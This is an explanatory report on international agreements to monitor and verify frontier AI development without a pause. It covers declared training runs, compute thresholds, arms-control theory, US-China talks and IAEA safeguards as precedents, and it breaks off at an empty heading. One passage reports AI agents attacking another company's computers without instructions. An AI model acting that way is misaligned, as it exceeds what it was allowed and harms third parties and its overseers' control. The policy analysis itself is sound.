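# International monitoring and transparency agreements for advanced AI, short of a pause

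## What monitoring without a pause means

Governments can agree to tell one another about the most advanced AI work in their countries, and to let outsiders check those reports, without agreeing to stop the work. This work is called *frontier AI*, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A *pause* is an agreed halt to training models beyond a stated level. An agreement that falls well short of a pause can still be demanding, because a state must usually reveal something it would rather keep secret to convince a rival that its reports are true.

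The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists, warns that competition over AI could become an arms race. It argues that trusted, confidential ways of checking claims about the technology could reduce tension.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers train AI models on AI chips, which are processors that perform many simple calculations at once. They put thousands of these chips in a data centre, link them with fast connections and supply power and cooling. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips. During a *training run*, the model makes predictions about an enormous body of text and other data, and software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its *weights*) to improve the predictions. Developers measure the computation in a run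 in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation. The number of FLOPs used to train a frontier model roughly doubled every six months over the decade before the UN brief.

The original training run produces a raw model. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write software or work through long tasks on its own. They give it examples of good work, or let it attempt problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. They may do this many times after a single original run, so there is often no single day on which a model is finished. After testing, the company may release the model as an online service or publish the weights for anyone to download. It can also keep the model private and use it for its own research before any outsider sees it, and a duty that begins at release does not cover that period.

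Nearly all the companies at the frontier are American or Chinese. The Chinese developers include large technology groups (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models across many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta were in between. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese developers about six and a half months behind and says the United States has roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the gap is six to seven months and would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow American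 work so closely.

Two governments could therefore cover most frontier developers, but not all the computers, because data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented capacity to Chinese companies. The US government has recently moved to restrict this practice.

### Transparency, monitoring and verification

People use these three words loosely, often interchangeably. The claim "this model was tested before release" illustrates how they differ.

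*Transparency* means that a company or state discloses information about its own AI work to the public or to other governments. Here it would be a document describing the company's tests and their results. Readers learn only what the company chose to describe and have to trust it about the rest. A *declaration* is a formal statement of this sort by a party to an agreement, about its facilities, chips, training runs or test results.

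*Monitoring* is the ongoing collection of information by someone other than the developer. Suppose an *AI institute*, a government body that tests advanced models, receives a record every time the developer tests a version of its model. The institute might see that testing began in March, stopped for two weeks and resumed on a different version. These records would give the institute much more information than a report at the end, though the developer may still write them itself.

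*Verification* is checking whether a declaration is true or a commitment has been kept. In this case, someone has to establish that the tests took place before the release date and that the tested model was the same one customers later received. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes some tools for this: tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic methods that prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights or the data. Dong also wants third parties to run tests that others can replicate.

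Even complete success here would establish only that the company tested the model, not that the tests would have caught a dangerous ability. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a survey of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that evaluating what frontier models can do is currently a difficult problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that techniques for examining a model's inner workings are still too weak to verify those workings reliably to anyone else. Outsiders may therefore be able to check fairly soon that a model was tested, but not that it is safe.

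A country can have the power to verify without having monitoring. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, explains that Chinese regulators can require security assessments before a company launches a public AI service, and can inspect the training data and algorithms behind it. These powers allow verification, but the rules do not provide for monitoring, which would give an independent evaluator a continuing place inside the company during development. The duties apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a model that its developer uses only in-house would seem to be exempt from most of them.

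Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, divide monitoring between states into unilateral methods, such as satellite pictures and intelligence work, and cooperative ones, in which one state tries to demonstrate its compliance and another examines the evidence. Arms-control negotiators call the unilateral kind *national technical means*. These methods can reveal a large data centre but are much less useful for finding out what it is doing. Physical access alone does not solve this problem because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an inspector standing beside a computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

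### The range of possible agreements

The least demanding step is for governments to have their companies publish reports on their models and tests. Incident warnings are slightly more demanding, since one government must alert another when an AI system has done something dangerous, such as breaking into computers abroad. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for these warnings. Governments can go further by exchanging unpublished data, such as test results or the number of large data centres on their soil. All of these are *confidence-building measures*, which reduce mistrust without limiting what a party may do.

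The next step, an agreement on declared and checked training runs, demands much more of states. A state announces its large runs before they begin and lets someone check that the announcement is accurate. Stricter agreements cap the size or speed of training, and the strictest impose a pause. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement for a pause, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in capability and restrict both the scale of training and certain research, while people kept access to today's safe applications.

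Every measure up to and including declared and checked training runs lets developers continue. When runs must be declared and checked, a company may train a model of any size if it declares the run and accepts the checks, so an undeclared run is a breach even if it would have been acceptable when declared. A cap prohibits some runs altogether. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, describes an agreement without a cap as a weaker bargain about warning, which is valuable because it makes surprise less damaging while development continues.

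Delays to release are hard to place on this scale. A government might require companies to hold back each new model for six months of safety tests. ChinaTalk distinguishes such rules from limits on computing power or automated research, because companies keep building during the delay and capabilities grow as fast as before.

Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and estimate, for one or two examples from each, whether states could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort. They estimate that states could verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal both now and in five years. The same is true of agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate some danger of misuse. They expect that states could verify rules about what data centres compute after five years, though not today, and that rules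 for AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then.

The "yes" deserves some weight because it was reached on pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many sites at little cost, that algorithms improve quickly, that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. But it is still a forecast, and it depends on verification hardware that somebody would first have to build and install in data centres. A state that signed an agreement this year on declared runs would rely on partial checks.

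The politics of late 2026 also favour undemanding agreements. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, President Trump said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports.

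### Two ways of sorting the checks

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists four ways to verify what developers do. The first relies on institutions, with people carrying out audits that require some access and trust. Software can keep audit trails that are hard to falsify, possibly using cryptography. Hardware can produce an *attestation*, a signed and tamper-evident statement about what it ran. Legal protection for whistleblowers lets employees report whether their employer's claims are true. The board notes that existing rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely on institutions and self-reporting, and it does not consider self-reporting a substitute for outside checks.

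Auditors already exist, but the experts in the brief disagree about whether hardware that rival states could rely on can be built. The most optimistic experts estimate that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. The board therefore expects that any system would have to begin with reports and audit trails and add the hardware later.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November, offers a second classification. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Judging by their names, oversight seems to correspond to the UN board's audits, proof to its cryptographic methods, and infrastructure to chips and data centres. The fit cannot be exact, because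 a chip that signs a statement about its own work supplies a proof and is also infrastructure.

The UN list is perhaps more useful for someone designing an agreement, since each entry is something a government could fund or write into law. Shih and colleagues emphasize a step that has to come earlier, which is turning a broad goal into a concrete claim that somebody can check. For example, the goal "test dangerous models" could become the claim "the company ran these tests on this model before this date." It makes sense to ask which method suits a claim only after it has been made this specific.

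### The example agreement

It helps to have one case to carry through the whole subject. Here it is:

> Two rival states agree to declare in advance every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and to accept checks on those declarations.

The figure is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. An Nvidia H100 chip can plausibly sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real use. At that rate, one chip would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. The duty would therefore apply to frontier developers but not to university laboratories.

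The example adapts a reference case in the War on the Rocks article, which names the United States and China as the parties and does not specify the amount of computation. In that case, national law requires AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat receives a limited set of these records and compares them with chip inventories. If something looks wrong, it can ask for *managed access*, an inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the question. The two governments agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

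The UN board's brief contains a simpler, related idea. A developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the computing power confirms the notification before granting access.

Any check on the example agreement has to address two questions: whether what a state declared is true (*correctness*) and whether it declared everything it should have (*completeness*). A state could describe four runs accurately and leave out a fifth, and checking the four, however thoroughly, would not reveal the fifth.

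The article describes its case as deliberately demanding and warns against treating it as a plan, partly because other countries also host chips and would have to cooperate. It also assumes that both governments want mutual warning. A threshold in FLOP measures the computation that goes into a model. As algorithms improve, the same computation yields a more capable model, so a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide each year to capability, which is what the other government most wants to know about.

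Very little of this is in place. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that American and Chinese companies do not currently give their governments the information that even the new incident channel would need to carry. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models as well. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the meeting Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead announced the two presidents' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is a promise about conduct, and monitoring it would be a separate task.

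| Element | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public reports | Companies can report voluntarily under an OECD framework |
| US reporting law | Some states have incident-reporting laws, but no federal law specifically requires such reports (Lee and Hedlin) |
| White House Accord | US companies' voluntary pledges include no duty to notify regulators (Lee and Hedlin) |
| Chinese law | Some public AI services need a security assessment before launch (The Indian Express) |
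| US-China incident channel | The two governments agreed on it in September, with details still open in mid-November (Veja) |
| US-China exchange of testing practices | Washington said in November that it expected one (The Straits Times) |
| Government testing bodies | The main US body has $15 million a year and the British one almost $90 million (Lee and Hedlin) |
| United Nations | A scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI exist without powers of inspection |
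| Declared and checked training runs | No two states have agreed to them |
| Caps or a pause | No international agreement imposes either |

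## Whether rival states would agree to be watched

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals that agreed to arm less could both save money without either becoming weaker relative to the other, but such agreements are rare. The usual explanation is that each side expects the other to cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse inspections. A state that intends to comply can let its rival inspect it, and with enough inspectors in enough places, neither side would have to trust the other.

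The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the watching state must see enough that it would probably catch cheating. (Coe and Vaynman use "transparency" for anything that lets a rival see, not only for disclosure.) Under the security requirement, the watching state must not see so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, there is no deal, even if both states would be better off with one.

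### The trade-off between transparency and security

In the simplest version of their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. Slightly simplified, the first state will not cheat secretly as long as

> δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, k is the cost of the attempt and τ is the chance that the watching state detects it. G is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than after being caught. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use it to reward good behaviour. δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state would lose if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. The right side is what it can expect to gain by cheating.

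A deal usually requires more monitoring (a higher τ) if weapons arrive quickly (a high λ) or greatly change the balance of power (a high G). This requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the more the watching state has seen, the better it would do in a conflict. A deal is possible when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If satellites and spies provide the minimum by themselves, neither state has to grant further access. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

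In the model, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if access revealed only whether a state was complying. On this account, the main obstacle is states' wish to keep everything else secret.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, which by their count cover arms races responsible for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding something. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials worry that inspections would endanger the regime. He lived in the palaces that were large enough to conceal a weapons programme, and the office that had concealed the weapons also ran his personal security. The CIA had already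 placed people in inspection teams while it was helping his opponents. Saddam therefore had good reasons to obstruct inspectors even with nothing to hide, and the obstruction contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to conceal. They failed to limit air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, a "bareness of the cupboard" that worried the First Lord of the Admiralty.

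The same two governments can also change their minds about how much inspection to accept. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any Soviet or American missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept its own proposal. The two governments reached agreement on intermediate-range missiles after negotiators narrowed the access. For example, a sensor outside a factory would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

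NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that the United States tends not to act on their violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The naval treaties and the missile treaty count against the first claim, although Japan and Germany later abandoned the naval limits. The second claim is harder to rebut. In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection deters cheating only because punishment follows, so a government that ignores violations removes the deterrent, however good its satellites are.

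Some of this criticism does not apply to an agreement to declare training runs, since neither side gives up any capability. But each side does give up the ability to surprise the other, which a state may also consider critical.

### AI data centres on two scales

Almost every weapon that governments have limited had some civilian counterpart, so knowing that a technology is dual-use does little to show whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe distinguish technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated.

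War on the Rocks describes missile silos as easy to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and have no other use. Biotechnology is hard to monitor, in its account, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial processes unrelated to weapons.

AI data centres fall between the two. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is about as easy to notice as a silo, but its purpose is harder to identify. Aditya Sinha points out in The New Indian Express (*Who gets to set AI's speed?*) that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks from the outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Data centres are close to the fermenter in how far they integrate civilian and military uses, since one cluster may serve university research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and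 military programmes, sometimes in the same week.

To confirm that a run was above or below the example agreement's threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they were. The same information would also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computers, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company organises its most valuable process. States are therefore more likely to agree to declare large sites than to declare what happens in them.

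An article in War on the Rocks proposes checks that reveal only whether a state is complying and let the inspected state confirm that nothing else was disclosed. The article calls it conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. It also warns that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored records using the AI systems of a few years from now. A long series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Nobody can estimate this risk with confidence today, and cautious officials will probably assume it is high.

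### The bargain in numbers

An example shows how these considerations interact. All the numbers in it are invented, and the points stand for whatever a government cares about.

Suppose two equally matched states are considering the example agreement. Each thinks there is a 20% chance in any year that the other will carry out a large secret run, and that it would lose 100 points scrambling to catch up after the surprise. Each therefore expects to lose 20 points a year. Checks that would catch half of all secret runs in time would save each state 10 of those points. Each has to weigh that benefit against the secrets the checks would expose.

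| Level of access | Chance of catching a secret run | Value of warning | Cost of exposed secrets | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and satellites | 10% | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Data-centre records and some managed access | 70% | 14 | 5 | +9 |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 95% | 19 | 30 | −11 |

The lightest arrangement, which relies on satellites, would not deter cheating. Suppose a state gains 30 points from a secret run that nobody notices and loses 20 if its rival catches it. If p is the chance of detection, the state does at least as well by complying only when 20p is at least 30(1 − p), so p must be at least 60%. Satellites have only a 10% chance of detecting the run. Unrestricted inspection would deter cheating, but its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, so only the middle arrangement works.

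That agreement could easily fail too. If the same data centres also ran military planning systems, the middle level of access might expose 16 points' worth of secrets instead of 5. Both governments would then be 2 points worse off than without an agreement, so they would reject it even though neither had intended to cheat.

Real governments have no such table, and where they draw the line is a political judgement. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty the two countries signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

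### If a lead lasts

The states in the example were evenly matched and expected to stay that way. If one of them is instead ahead, and a successful secret run would bring it lasting dominance worth 200 points, it has a stronger reason to cheat. Honesty is then the better choice only when 20p is at least 200(1 − p), so p, the chance of detection, has to reach about 91%. Only unrestricted inspection detects cheating that reliably, and it exposes too much.

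Better technology would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose checks never missed a secret training run and exposed nothing else. Suppose also that without an agreement the leader has a one-in-eight chance of reaching dominance before its rival can react, and that giving the rival early warning would remove that chance. The leader would lose 25 points by agreeing and gain only 20 from even perfect warning about the trailing state, so it would do better to refuse. War on the Rocks makes the same point, arguing that reciprocal warning is attractive as long as neither side is confident that a temporary lead will become permanent.

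This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's result that harmless monitoring always makes a deal possible, because in their model the watching state compensates the one it watches. If the trailing state would lose as much from the leader's dominance as the leader would gain, the trailing state gains 45 points from perfect checks and could compensate the leader for the 5 points the leader loses. It might do so with a concession on trade or a territorial dispute. Nobody seems to have publicly proposed such compensation for AI, and a leader that expects to dominate may think it can extract the same concession later without giving anything in return.

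Much depends on what the leading state believes. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American developer, argues that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. According to Sinha, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A government that believed this literally, and was sure of winning, would have no reason to warn anyone. A government that believed the prize was enormous but was unsure who would get it would value warning all the more. With American developers about six months ahead, it is not obvious which of these describes the US government.

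### American arguments about watching, slowing and stopping

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for a pause, or even for an agreement, which may help to explain why so many people from competing companies could sign. Their reason is that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. That is a sound argument for building ways to check on rivals, since a government that cannot see whether others are slowing will not slow either, but it does not show that the rivals would accept the checks. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the developer Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that pacing works only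 if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the signatories. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports how he ranks possible agreements between governments by feasibility. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release would be harder to agree on, a speed limit on self-improving AI systems harder still, and a full slowdown or pause the hardest.

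Amodei ranks the agreements by how hard it would be to get governments to accept them, not by how hard they would be to verify. A ban on helping to make biological weapons is easy to sign because nobody admits to wanting them, but verifying it could mean examining how people use a model. The ranking has no separate level for declaring large training runs, although a speed limit would need something like it. Amodei compares the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast an AI system is improving itself. This is a serious objection to signing such a limit now and a reason to start with declarations.

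Amodei also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is plausible if both sides slow down together, but without verification neither could know that the other had. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely.

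People who want a halt disagree with that last judgement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose postponing AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades, until people know how to make it safe. They ask how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%. For anyone with this worry, monitoring alone is a weak response. Under the example agreement, a company could declare a run in advance, pass every check and still produce a system that nobody can control.

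This criticism is right about monitoring as a final goal, but it is less convincing as a reason to skip monitoring, because a halt would need the same declarations and checks, and more of them. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement limiting a state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to zero, where a small violation matters much more. A pause is closer to the limit of zero. The MIRI drafters concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement would give up the American lead. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon and propose reaching it in stages. A supporter of a pause could therefore accept monitoring as an early stage, while reasonably fearing that governments would stop there.

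Writing for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond to the employees' statement in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and want to prepare for restraint without yet deciding on it. They recommend that the United States develop verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other, and that it extend its lead over China to gain time and leverage. These aims conflict, because a longer lead might persuade China to negotiate but also gives Washington more to lose by being open once talks begin.

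President Trump rejects "globalist" regulation of AI altogether, and according to Sinha he called fear of AI a "hoax". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Industries often welcome rules that keep out competitors, and critics of the AI companies suspect them of wanting regulation for this reason. The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a few laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everyone. That is an objection to companies writing the rules, and it applies much less to two governments exchanging information. Trump's government has agreed to an incident channel with Beijing, so its opposition does not seem to cover every kind of disclosure. Giving foreign officials access to American data centres would be much harder to reconcile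 with what he has said.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, think the politics will change suddenly. In an interview with Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect a disaster with many deaths to send Trump directly to Xi, at a time when nobody can confidently verify what China is doing. That disaster is speculative, but checks would have to be prepared before any emergency, because leaders who decide to cooperate during one can use only those that already exist. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) describes historical work by Vaynman suggesting that leadership changes and unrest at home can open the way to arms control, so present refusals may not last.

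### Chinese suspicion and the record of talks

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules a year later and has recently acted against Chinese companies renting such chips abroad. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wants to keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment and to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety at the same time.

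China could easily see monitoring as a trap. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposed slowdown an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That is propaganda, but China does have a real reason to worry. If it declared its chips and large training runs, Washington would learn how well the export controls were working and where to tighten them. Saddam Hussein had a similar but more desperate fear, that his rival would use what the inspectors learned for another campaign against him. A promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls would help, though China would have no good way to check that the Americans were keeping it.

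Chinese experts have not rejected verification. Dong, of Tsinghua University, called for proof instead of promises, and Chinese researchers worked with Western colleagues on methods that both countries might use. Demanding proof can be a way to put off an agreement until the technology is perfect, but it is also a fair response to American companies whose safety commitments are mostly voluntary. The demand is best judged by whether those making it would accept the same checks at home, and Beijing has not said that it would.

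Official talks between the US and China have mostly avoided the question of whether they would agree to be monitored. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. No second round followed under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. Around the time of the 2026 summit, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argued that sharing safety practices would serve American interests, partly because one Chinese model refused requests about biological weapons less reliably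 than American ones did. The understanding that Bessent announced in November 2026 extended the principle of human involvement to military decisions more widely.

The understandings of 2024 and 2026 fit Coe and Vaynman's theory fairly well. They were easy to reach because they don't require either government to give the other access to anything, but this also means that neither can tell whether the other is keeping its word. As a next step, Brookings suggests regular exchanges in which each government describes how it assesses and handles a specific danger, without negotiating. These meetings would expose few secrets, but they also wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

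### Does seeing a rival's progress calm a race?

A government that cannot see what its rival is doing has to guess, and it often overestimates the threat. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because they expected Iraq to hide the evidence well. Better information would have been reassuring, since Iraq was less dangerous than they feared. But information can also cause alarm when a rival turns out to be further ahead than expected. If China declared a training run ten times larger than any in America, Congress would probably hear a case for building more data centres rather than for restraint.

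Much of the AI race is already visible. Anyone can compare released models on public tests, and every few months analysts publish estimates of the gap between the United States and China. None of this has noticeably calmed either side. Declarations would add mainly nonpublic information about planned training runs and models that companies are using internally. This information is the most likely to alarm a rival, but it would at least arrive early enough for the two governments to discuss it.

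A theoretical model that Sinha describes, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes four situations. In the first, both states pause, and in the second, both race regardless of what they know. In the third, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage, so monitoring should help a great deal. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the trailing state sprints to overtake it. In the model, the trailing state stops sprinting if it comes to expect greater harm from a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut.

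If that is right, evidence of danger is more likely than evidence of progress to slow a race. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's computers without instructions to do so, Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed his essay within 48 hours. Sinha notes that the endorsements committed nobody to anything, since nobody specified a pace. Still, they came from competitors who had been racing one another for years. An agreement to exchange only the dates and sizes of training runs would give each government most of the evidence of its rivals' progress but very little evidence of danger.

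## Treaties that send inspectors

Governments have admitted foreign inspectors to uranium plants, chemical factories and missile bases for decades, despite the secrets at stake. Four arrangements are the obvious models for AI: the nuclear safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Chemical Weapons Convention, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, and the worldwide network of sensors that detects nuclear tests. Each depends on physical evidence that can be measured. Inspectors can weigh uranium, identify a nerve agent from a trace of it and count the warheads on a missile, and a seismometer can record an explosion on another continent. AI agreements can borrow from these arrangements where there is something comparable to measure.

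### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks on their civilian nuclear industries. In mid-2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Most follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It limits the purpose of safeguards to detecting in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful uses, and deterring such diversion through the risk of early detection.

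The state makes the declarations. It runs a national accounting system for all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and divides its plants into zones called material balance areas. It sends the IAEA an opening inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that it reports each change in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. The calculation is the one a shop would use:

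> material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg should have 210 kg left. If its staff measure 209.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. Imprecise instruments and plutonium that collects in pipes and filters can explain the difference without any theft, so the IAEA gives the figure with its margin of error.

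IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's own records, take independent measurements and check that the instruments work. They also install equipment that monitors the plant between visits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* gives as examples cameras in spent fuel storage areas and seals on reactor components. If a seal is intact, inspectors know that nobody has opened the container since they last measured its contents. They call this continuity of knowledge, and it is easily lost. In June 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost continuity at the Iranian sites attacked a year earlier, because its inspectors had not had access since the attacks.

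Two numbers determine how hard the inspectors look. The *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 0.4 kg in the example is a twentieth of a significant quantity. The *detection time* is how long inspectors have to notice a diversion. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that it should roughly match the time a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into bomb components:

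| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either, inside spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

A store of separated plutonium therefore needs much more frequent checks than a pond of spent fuel.

The standard text also caps routine inspections. Each year, a reactor can receive at most a sixth of a person-year of inspection, or about 50 days of one inspector's work. For a large plant handling plutonium or enriched uranium, the annual cap is 30√E inspector-days, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its yearly throughput, in adjusted kilograms. Quadrupling E therefore doubles the cap. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, a little more than two for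 each on average.

The host state keeps several protections. It normally gets a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at the most sensitive plants, though the IAEA may make some visits at random without notice. During routine inspections, inspectors can go only to agreed "strategic points". The state can turn down individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the ones it accepts. It can also ask the IAEA to examine a sensitive design on the state's premises, so that no copy leaves the country. An AI agreement could use the same rule for training records, so that inspectors could read them at the company's office but not take copies.

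### Iraq and the undeclared sites

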